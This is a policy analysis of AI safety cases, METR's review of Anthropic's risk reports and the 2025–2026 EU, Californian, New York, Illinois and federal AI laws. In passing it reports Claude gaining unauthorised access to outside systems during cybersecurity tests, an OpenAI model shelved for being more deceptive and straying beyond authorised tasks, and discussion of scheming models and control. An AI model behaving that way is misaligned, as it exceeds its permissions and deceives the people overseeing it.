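A companion study examined the situation in October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the study, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing, staffing and test scores. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

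METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. These estimates are too rough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so a safety policy that depends on a threshold of 2 leaves the decision to whoever chooses the method and the wording. Anthropic chose both in August, and METR found out only because the company let it read the private version.

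Readers still had to take much of METR's account on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. Publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the danger, which is a good reason to withhold the evidence from the public but not from a regulator, who could read it in confidence and act on it.

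### Did the reviewers mature?

METR's access improved without a law. In the October 2025 pilot it read drafts of a report about models already on sale, and a year later it was interviewing researchers and studying unreleased models' scores. In September 2026 Amodei promised outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk that AI agents inside these companies might operate without permission. No company could veto the resulting industry report, though METR had not designed the exercise to hold companies firmly to account.

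Preparing for a reviewer can turn up problems. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, staff gathering transcripts to share with METR noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth incident in it. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

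The fourth incident happened in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Nobody had found it when Anthropic reported on that model in February or when METR reviewed those reports in March and May. Both examined the argument carefully, but neither could take the incident into account. A rule requiring developers to report incidents would not have solved this problem on its own, because Anthropic did not know about the incident.

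Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR lacks independence, staff and any authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Its published verdicts were often unwelcome, which is some evidence against partiality, and it took no payment for the November study. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic could refuse individual requests and decide what readers saw, and METR could only describe the gaps.

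In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), written in a personal capacity, Ajeya Cotra of METR called plans for "verifying" and "auditing" companies premature. She wrote that companies do not make structured, standardised claims that an auditor could check. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control, and it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on alignment tests. She concluded that the field cannot develop standards while it depends on judgements that outsiders cannot inspect.

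This counts against the voluntary-first path, a point that Buhl and colleagues did not emphasise. They expected best practices to emerge from use, but practices spread only if other people can see them. When a company redacts the most informative evidence so that only its own staff and one reviewer see it, a future regulator, a rival's safety team and most researchers cannot learn from it.

Staffing is a further limit. This review took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about six person-months, compared with the four that outsiders spent on Google DeepMind's scheming case. If twelve companies each published two reports a year, each with three sections, reviewing every section as deeply would take nearly 40 people working full-time. A government could afford that, but in 2026 few people had ever done this work.

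### Is a risk report a safety case?

Specialists disagreed on whether to prioritise safety cases, and several preferred something like Anthropic's reports. Joshua Clymer, whose 2024 paper helped introduce safety cases to AI, thought risk reports were the better choice in the near term. They take less work, and companies can report the dangers they observe without having to persuade everyone that their systems are safe. Ryan Greenblatt feared that writing a safety case would put researchers in the mindset of defending a model. An anonymous expert favoured safety cases, arguing that developers want to release potentially unsafe AI and should therefore have to justify doing so.

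Feakins and colleagues thought that Greenblatt's complaint applied to badly written safety cases, and that safety engineers had long made the same complaint. Writers of good safety cases collect evidence about risk as they go, as Greenblatt wanted researchers to do. Feakins and colleagues also disputed AISI researchers' suggestion that arguments about a company's organisation and culture matter mainly for weak systems. They argued that the more capable and opaque a system is, the more its safety depends on the organisation around it.

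By that standard, the August report is better than many of the proposals Feakins and colleagues criticised in March. Anthropic examined how it trained the models and how its own staff used them, as well as what happened when customers used them. But the report appeared a month after the period it covered and described models that already existed. Anthropic's policy does not require the company to change a model when METR finds an argument inadequate.

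### Would a company stop?

In January 2025, Greenblatt estimated that if a company built AI within four years that could outperform the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work, the company would have a less than 20% chance of being able to make a "high-assurance" safety case. By high assurance he meant something like a total risk of existential catastrophe below 0.25% over the company's lifetime.

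Greenblatt reasoned that even if all the available evidence looked favourable and reduced the chance that a model was scheming to 3%, which he thought optimistic, the developer would still have to reduce the risk about twelvefold, for example by showing that its restrictions would contain a scheming model. He thought there was about a 40% chance that even a tenfold reduction by this route would be infeasible without crippling the company. The developer would also need security strong enough to withstand the most determined operations of the most capable states. Help from earlier AI systems might add the equivalent of six years of research, but most of it would come from systems so capable that they would need safety cases of their own.

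He expected companies to go ahead without such a case, and did not think the more responsible ones should hold back, since they could use their models to reduce the danger from others. A year later, Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its unilateral commitment. His forecast concerns more capable systems than those METR reviewed, so its main prediction remains untested. But Anthropic's policy has moved in the direction he expected.

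OpenAI's conduct in September 2026 is the best evidence on the other side. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. No regulator had ordered the delay, and it must have hurt OpenAI commercially, since its rivals release models every few months. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic had also reported slowing part of their training to improve safety.

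The episode shows that a company's own tests can stop a release. Greenblatt expected companies to delay for short periods over safety but doubted that any would accept a pause of years. The episode does not refute him, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. One decision also does not show what OpenAI would have done if the successor had failed too.

### Companies that do not volunteer

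Anthropic and Google DeepMind are poor guides to the rest of the industry, because a company that publishes its reasoning for outsiders to criticise is likely to be more careful, or at least more confident, than one that does not. If METR found Anthropic's argument far from adequate, there is no reason to expect better from companies that have shown nobody an argument. Those companies may be doing worse, and more practice by Anthropic would not reveal it.

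Even careful companies can stop volunteering. Outside review is partly optional under Anthropic's policy, and Mowshowitz points out that the trust that oversees the company could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not. Anthropic has also promised to follow its industry-wide recommendations if competitors do the same, but voluntary disclosure cannot guarantee that it will know what competitors do.

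Anthropic acknowledges the problem in its policy, writing that the recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all relevant frontier developers, decided which of them must argue for the safety of their systems, and judged which arguments were adequate. In the meantime, independent bodies could enforce standards through voluntary arrangements. Anthropic thus outlined an adequacy duty while its own arguments were still failing to persuade METR.

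## What became law: the European Union and three American states

The European Union (EU) requires developers of the most powerful models to keep certain risks at an acceptable level, and it lets officials take a model off the market. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish safety frameworks, follow them and report serious incidents. Illinois will also require yearly outside audits from 2028. No legislature has required a safety case by that name, though the EU's requirement comes close to one.

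### The European Union: a report on every model

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a category for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning that their advanced capabilities could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is in this category. The threshold in the American laws is ten times as high. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four duties in Article 55: developers must test these models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

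The Act does not fix an acceptable level of risk or name the tests. Buhl and colleagues had thought regulators might want to wait until they could tell developers what they expected. The EU instead set a start date first and asked independent experts to write the expectations in the meantime. The chairs who drafted the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice included Yoshua Bengio, who had called for immediate regulation, and Markus Anderljung, who had co-written the staged proposal with Buhl. The European Commission had appointed them nine months before they issued a statement reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, according to that statement. The Code appeared on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began.

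Under the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), a developer that has signed the Code takes these steps for each model.

1. It identifies the systemic risks. It must always consider help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation of people.
2. It analyses each risk by testing the model, working out how harm could come about, and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be.
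3. It compares the results with criteria in its own company-wide framework, leaving a safety margin. It may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable.
4. It writes a Model Report, which describes the model and the evidence, justifies the judgement that the risks are acceptable, and names the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The developer must also explain how it reached the decision and whether outsiders contributed.
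5. It gives the report to the Commission's AI Office. BCLP, a law firm, notes that this must happen before the developer places the model on the market. The developer must update the report if the justification weakens.

The Model Report contains the four parts of a safety case that Buhl and colleagues described: a scope, an objective, an argument and evidence. The developer must also state when the argument would fail. But each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies could reach different verdicts on similar models. The chapter covers models, not the finished systems built on them, although developers should consider how others will foreseeably use a model. The AI Office does not have to accept a report before the developer starts selling the model, whereas HSE had to accept an offshore safety case before the installation could operate.

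The drafters dealt with immature methods by setting a standard that rises as tests improve, without any change to the text. This reduces the danger of locking in today's methods. Signatories acknowledge that they will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. This exception spares developers of plainly weak models some expense, but it gives little relief to developers of strong ones, because behavioural tests seldom rule anything out conclusively.

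The EU's Code of Practice also allows for the shortage of reviewers. Signatories generally have to bring in independent outside evaluators, but a developer that searches properly and finds nobody qualified may proceed without them. This exception was sensible in 2025, but it could become an easy excuse if the AI Office does not check how hard developers looked.

#### What signing changes

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's duties are mandatory. A developer that signs can show compliance by doing what the Code describes, and CSET expects it to have less administrative work and more legal certainty. A developer that does not sign has a heavier burden of proof in practice, because it must persuade the Commission that its alternative method is adequate as well as defend its model.

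CSET also judged that the chapter set a minimum standard "far beyond current industry practices". The drafters drew on companies' existing frameworks, among other sources, but did not simply copy them into law.

#### Enforcement in late 2026

The duties applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents and information, evaluate a model and require access to it, order corrective measures, have a model withdrawn and impose fines, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report from the Chinese business news service Yicai. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

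The Commission can therefore block a model, but the model stays on sale unless the Commission acts. This is an adequacy duty backed by a power to block. Bengio and colleagues proposed something similar, but they also wanted governments to be ready to license the most capable models in advance.

The AI Office began modestly, sending its first formal requests for information to developers on 24 August. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in Europe, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office had been very cooperative until then, but now expected developers to have their documents ready and to have either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and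 appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement of the AI Act began. Reviewing twelve companies' reports as deeply as METR studied Anthropic's research speed-up would take about 40 people, and the unit must also run its own tests and follow up incidents.

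Incident reporting is a weakness of the Act. BCLP explains that developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and within two days if a model causes serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure. Yet 高 quotes Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who led its work on the Act, complaining that the EU learned of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face from a company's blog post. Even if the reporting duty covered that break-in, the Commission could not yet have punished a failure to report it.

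A 2026 amendment to the AI Act postponed its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring or medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not postpone the duties on developers of general-purpose models, although they have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

### California: "trust but verify"

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom turned to the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its three leaders included Fei-Fei Li, who had criticised the bill, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group published its final report in June 2025. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill that followed, reports that the group drew on empirical research, historical case studies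 and modelling.

The group called its approach "trust but verify". Because companies have most of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence. Public bodies then check their claims. The Carnegie study *Trust but Verify* (2026), whose lead writer was Scott Singer, presents this as a way out of the "evidence dilemma" described in the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the choice between acting too early and acting too late. If disclosure comes first, later rules can rest on better evidence, as Casper and colleagues had argued in defence of process rules.

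Senator Wiener, who had written SB 1047, put the approach into a new bill. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect in January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The main duties fall on "large" developers, with revenue above $500 million a year:

- **Framework.** The developer must publish and follow a framework that covers ten topics, including its capability thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors and handling of risks from its own internal use of models. If it changes the framework materially, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.
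- **Transparency report.** By the time it releases a model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved.
- **Internal use.** It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.
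- **Incidents.** It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
- **Honesty.** It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its framework. A reasonable statement made in good faith is exempt.

The act also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of such incidents if they warn the authorities about serious dangers. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company and monthly updates on the company's response. If an employee shows that a protected warning contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. California's act places no similar burden on developers to prove that their models are safe.

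#### What the legislature left out

SB 53 omits SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it also drops the annual audits, extends the deadline for reporting incidents from 72 hours to 15 days, and replaces penalties linked to the cost of computing with a cap of $1 million per violation. That cap is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered.

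The committee's analysis shows that the bill was closer to a safety case in July 2025 than when it passed. If releasing a model would pose a catastrophic risk, the July text required the developer to publish its reasoning for going ahead, the process that led to the decision and the limits of the assessments behind it. The developer also had to publish how much access outside evaluators had received and any limits on what they could say. The final act requires only summaries of the assessments and their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A developer can comply by reporting that it tested the model and found the risk low, without explaining how the tests support that finding.

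This makes SB 53 weaker than the submission duty Buhl and colleagues described, under which officials would at least receive the whole argument. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill "light-touch" and, in a later analysis, "very light-touch", explaining that the aim was to ensure safety through transparency.

SB 53 does impose one substantive obligation, because a developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty. This makes voluntary promises legally binding, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. The act sets no minimum for what a framework must promise, and a lawyer advising any developer would now recommend cautious wording. Anthropic loosened its framework less than two months after the act took effect, though it gave competition as the reason and there is no evidence that the law prompted the change.

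The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Three of its four types require a death, an injury, or a catastrophe that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An attack such as the one on Hugging Face would count only if it fitted the fourth type, and lawyers could argue over every part of that type's definition. The July 2025 text had also included any loss of control that damaged property. Singer and colleagues now list the reporting of serious incidents among the things California needs to improve.

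#### The audits that did not survive

The Working Group had recommended third-party assessments, so the committee proposed that developers be audited yearly on whether they followed their own safety protocols. The audits would not have started until 2030, to give "the nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. Legislators removed the requirement before the bill passed.

That leaves the "verify" half of the approach rather weak. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, and the Attorney General can sue, but the act does not require any official to read a framework and judge its quality. Developers may also redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, provided they keep the originals for five years.

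Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, writing that its requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed, and would stop companies from cutting back on disclosure to keep up with competitors. This is a fair argument for a legal minimum. It also shows how far SB 53 differs from the European Code, which called for more than developers were already doing. Anthropic wanted later rules to require more detail about tests and safeguards, and to let regulators update the requirements.

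### New York: the same duties and a regulator

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Mondaq, a legal news service, pointed out that this phrase left open what counted as unreasonable. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the bill originally set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

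Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December, on condition that legislators amend it. The law firm Davis Polk says the amendments brought the act more into line with California's. They removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases. According to IAPP, they also cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million and dropped the requirement that developers publish their safety plans before releasing a model. Developers must still report incidents within 72 hours. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

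New York's main addition is a permanent office within the state's financial regulator to administer the law. In September 2026 the office hired its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, formerly the chief lawyer of a software company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Governor Hochul suggested that the state might later require safeguards such as a "kill switch".

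In November, large developers could begin registering with the office, and had to do so by 1 January, according to 張's *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (2026). On the same day, Hochul announced a research centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help the office review companies' frameworks. The state plans to bring together more than 80 researchers there. A week later, the Attorney General set up an AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

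Buhl and colleagues wanted skilled reviewers in place before regulators relied on safety cases. New York passed its law first, and the need to administer it then gave the state a reason to pay for reviewers. Kolt and colleagues thought government expertise would develop this way. It is not yet clear whether the reviewers will be good at assessing frameworks, or whether developers will have to respond to their findings. The amended act does not let the office reject a framework for having poor safeguards.

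### Illinois: audits from 2028

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes it as very similar in scope and substance to the other two state laws, apart from the audits. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the start date as 1 January 2027, with some obligations, including the audits, starting a year later.

Under the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed, a large developer would hire an independent auditor once a year. The auditor would need experience working with specialists in frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The auditor would receive all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but the developer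 could require it to read them on the premises without taking notes.

The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material departures, and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail. It must also describe its methods and the information it reviewed, and the lead auditor must sign the report. These rules would have helped with the Nimrod, whose independent adviser signed off the safety case without reading any of the manufacturer's reports. An Illinois auditor who did the same would have to disclose it in the report or misstate what it had reviewed.

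The audit's scope is the weak point. The auditor checks whether the developer has a framework covering the required topics, follows it, and has met its disclosure duties. The auditor does not assess whether the framework is strict enough or whether a particular model is safe, so a developer with a weak framework could pass every year. Cullen heard much the same complaint about British railway auditors.

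The state may not learn much more than the public. Under the Senate's text, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days, and officials who ask for the report also receive a redacted version. METR's review of Anthropic had already shown that redactions can hide weaknesses.

Even so, Illinois went further than anyone else in the United States. Another law firm, Cooley (2026), described the law as part of a shift from documents that developers write about themselves to independent verification.

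### The four laws side by side

| | European Union | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Document required** | A company framework and a Model Report for each model | A company framework, a transparency report for each model, and summaries of risks from internal use | Much the same as California, plus registration | Much the same as California, plus a disclosure statement and a yearly audit report |
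| **Standard of adequacy** | Systemic risks must be acceptable, judged with methods that are often state of the art | None for the level of risk. The developer must follow its own framework and not mislead. | As in California | As in California, with an auditor checking compliance |
| **Reviewer** | The AI Office | Nobody for frameworks. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports. | A new state office, with help from a university centre | An independent auditor whom the developer hires |
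| **Power to block a model as unsafe** | Yes, usually after release | No | No | No |
| **Maximum fine** | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| **Start** | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits from January 2028 |

A developer that sells everywhere can meet most of these requirements with one set of documents. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written as if by an imaginary company, draws mainly on the European Code and less on California's SB 53. A company that prepares a Model Report for the EU's AI Office will have little left to do under SB 53 beyond publishing summaries. The American public may see less than the AI Office does, because the Code does not require a developer to publish the full report.

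### Duties that start later

Legislators who thought that methods or reviewers were not ready could pass a duty with a later start date instead of waiting to legislate. They have done so several times, with mixed results.

| Delayed duty | Original start | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| EU enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models | August 2026 | Began on time |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | August 2026 and August 2027 | Legislators moved the dates to December 2027 and August 2028 |
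| Yearly audits under California's SB 53 | 2030 | Legislators dropped them before the bill passed |
| Yearly audits in Illinois | January 2028 | Still due |

A legal deadline gives auditors and regulators a reason to prepare. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the Illinois timetable leaves about a year and a half to build up auditing expertise. An investor can fund an auditing firm that will have customers in 2028, but would have little reason to fund one based only on a recommendation to "consider" legislation once best practices exist. The British offshore regulations similarly gave existing installations two and a half years to obtain an accepted safety case.

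The two European cases suggest that a legal deadline is more likely to hold when the guidance for meeting it is ready. Independent experts wrote the Code for general-purpose models in under a year. The rules for high-risk systems depended on formal technical standards, which were late, and the Commission cited the missing standards when it proposed the postponement. If that was why the dates moved, a law that delays a duty also needs to give someone a deadline for writing the guidance. Otherwise, the immaturity of the methods will be used again to argue for more delay.

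California's experience also suggests that a distant deadline makes a requirement easier to drop. Audits due in 2030 had no auditors or customers to defend them in 2025, so legislators could drop them with little political risk. Illinois chose an earlier date and has kept it so far.

Delay also works only if legislators write the duty into law. The three states delayed audits or enforcement, but none set a date after which a developer's safety argument must be adequate. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027, but only to the definitions of which models and developers the act covers. Under the Senate's text of the Illinois act, the state's emergency agency may recommend any changes to it in a report due by January 2029, by which time the agency should have seen the first audits.

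### First stage or substitute?

The American laws do look like stages. An analyst at George Washington University says they appear to be deliberately coordinated, with California contributing transparency, New York an oversight office and Illinois the audits (Dunne, 2026). The audit requirement that California dropped in 2025 became law in Illinois within a year. Supporters of the Illinois bill called it only a first step, according to the local news group CNHI.

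Singer and colleagues take the same view of SB 53, calling it "a critical first step" that "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also list decisions the state still has to make, such as which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort through incident reports. Those choices could make the act considerably stronger or weaker without new legislation. The writers know the subject well, but not all of them are detached from it. One now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, and Cuéllar, who helped lead the Working Group, has since joined Anthropic.

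The claim that disclosure will produce the evidence for better rules is still hard to test, because California's first official summary of incident reports is not due until 2027 and neither New York nor Illinois has begun. In 2026, researchers learned about the weaknesses of Anthropic's safety arguments mainly from METR, which had voluntary access to unredacted documents. No state law would have given METR that access, and summaries would have shown much less.

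California and New York each passed a bill that barred developers from releasing unreasonably dangerous models, but neither ban became law. A July 2025 Carnegie Endowment commentary described a shift in state bills after SB 1047 from liability towards transparency, partly in response to the controversy over that bill. By 2026 CSIS saw an emerging consensus on publishing and implementing safety frameworks. That consensus could lead to stricter rules, but legislators could also stop there, since a company that publishes its framework can tell them it is already regulated.

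On this evidence, the state laws are a first step towards outside auditing and, for now, a substitute for any duty to show that a model is safe enough. Legislators could still add such a duty, but none of the three acts commits them to do so, or to debate it by a certain date.

The difference showed at a New York City Council hearing in October 2026. According to 張, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google would not promise to automatically hold back a model that failed an independent safety test. None of the three state laws requires a company to hold back such a model unless its own framework does. A company that had signed the European Code would have to explain to the AI Office why the risk was still acceptable, and the Office could take the model off the market if it disagreed.

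## Who drafts the standard: developers' part in templates, frameworks and the 2026 federal bills

If a law requires an adequate safety argument, someone has to define "adequate". In Europe, independent experts drafted the guidance. American legislators built on frameworks that companies had written for themselves, and by October 2026 Anthropic was circulating its own draft of a federal law. Political scientists use the term "regulatory capture" for cases where companies shape the rules that govern them to their own benefit.

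Critics of the voluntary-first path fear regulatory capture because the law would start from the practices companies chose in the voluntary years. An early mandate raises the same fear among its critics, since a new regulator without its own experts would have to ask developers what to require.

### What a developer stands to gain

A developer has reason to favour safety arguments that its models already satisfy. A company with good filters against biological weapons and poor monitoring of its AI agents would prefer a template built around filters. This preference need not be dishonest, since people tend to trust the methods they know.

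Developers also benefit if a standard accepts evidence that only their staff can check, because redaction can hide weaknesses, as it did in the public version of Anthropic's August report.

Cost is another motive. If a yearly audit cost $5 million, it would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with $5 billion in revenue and 10% at one with $50 million, so the larger company might welcome a requirement that its rival cannot afford.

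There are still good reasons to involve developers. They see new models first and know where their tests fail. Anthropic found many of the ambiguities in its safety framework only by using it, and an official drafting the same text would probably have missed them too. Rules that resemble what companies already do are also cheaper to adopt. And a government can act quickly if industry has already written a standard, as American offshore regulators did after the Deepwater Horizon explosion.

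### Who wrote the templates, and what legislators copied

Developers did not write the best-known early templates. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and AISI wrote the 2024 cyber template, and AISI published a template for inability arguments. Companies did have some influence. AISI worked on safety case sketches with two of them, and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had co-written the 2023 paper with Anderljung that recommended standards for frontier AI. The cyber template also set out reasoning that companies already relied on, so existing practice was the natural starting point.

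Developers had a larger part in the worked examples. Google DeepMind wrote the safety case on scheming, and Anthropic wrote the sabotage and risk reports. In 2026, an official looking for a long, finished argument about a real model would mostly have found documents written by the company that sold the model.

Company frameworks had a more direct effect on the law. Anthropic published the first in 2023. The California committee that handled SB 1047 defended the bill's requirements as things developers already said they did, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53 because it would formalise existing practices. In its June 2026 proposal for a federal blueprint, OpenAI wanted Congress to build on the laws of California, New York and Illinois. All three laws let a company choose its own risk thresholds and then hold it to them.

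The European Code went well beyond industry practice, which shows that a voluntary period does not have to end this way. Its drafters started from much the same company frameworks as the American legislators, so the difference probably comes from who drafted the rules and how free they were to ask for more.

### The House bills of summer 2026

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), large developers would have to publish a framework for catastrophic risk and hire "independent verification organizations" licensed by the head of CAISI. The draft would also stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*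 (2026) reports opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought overriding so much state law made it harmful on balance.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows the bill waiting in committee. Under the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), four parties would share the job of saying what is safe enough:

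1. Congress sets the general test. A developer must reduce risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is.
2. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security has 180 days to write minimum requirements for frameworks, and must review them every year.
3. The developer writes its framework and chooses the risk thresholds in it.
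4. A licensed verifier proposes its own benchmarks and methods for judging whether the developer meets the general test. The Under Secretary may grant a licence only after finding every part of that plan adequate.

The bill comes closer than any of the three state laws to an adequacy duty, because an outsider would judge whether the safeguards are good enough as well as whether the company followed its own rules. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praised it for leaving detailed technical standards out of the statute, and Fathom, which supports independent verification, made the same point. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argued that the government should license verifiers instead of running the tests itself because the tests do not exist yet. Here the argument from immature methods supports a mandate, one in which verifiers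 compete to develop the tests.

The general test is looser than it sounds. Suppose a developer expects $50 billion of benefits from a model and puts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 1%. The expected loss is $10 billion, so on a plain reading the model passes, even though a 1% chance is a thousand times the strictest limit that Wasil and colleagues suggested. The developer would also know more than anyone else about the expected benefits and would have a strong incentive to estimate them generously.

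Anthropic's policy weighs benefits against risks in much the same way as the bill. This similarity does not show that Anthropic shaped the bill, since regulators in many fields weigh benefits against risks.

Two other provisions affect developers' influence over the standard. Developers would choose and hire their verifiers, but a verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, or if its methods became obsolete. That gives verifiers a reason to be strict. The Under Secretary could raise but not lower the thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending that decide which companies the law covers. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could extend the law to those models.

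The bill's size thresholds make it a poor tool for driving out small rivals. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, a developer needs a licensed verifier only if, over three years, it has more than $5 billion in revenue and spends at least $10 billion on AI development. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, or $365 million for a violation lasting a year, while California caps fines at $1 million per violation.

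In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model for 45 days after a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and for renewable 90-day periods after a full finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would bear the burden of proof, but the suspension could take effect before the hearing.

Another House bill, Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, would give developers an explicit part in setting a standard. It would require them to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches within seven days. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), the Commerce Department would consult developers and other experts in deciding what must be reported, partly to avoid unnecessary burdens on the industry. Such consultation is ordinary, and the department would probably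 write worse thresholds without it, but it would give companies a say in which of their own accidents count as reportable.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft on 16 October 2026. In June the company had told Congress not to block state AI rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law, according to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026), and had asked for independent safety tests of the most powerful models. The draft did include outside evaluation, and critics objected mostly to the terms.

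#### The court test

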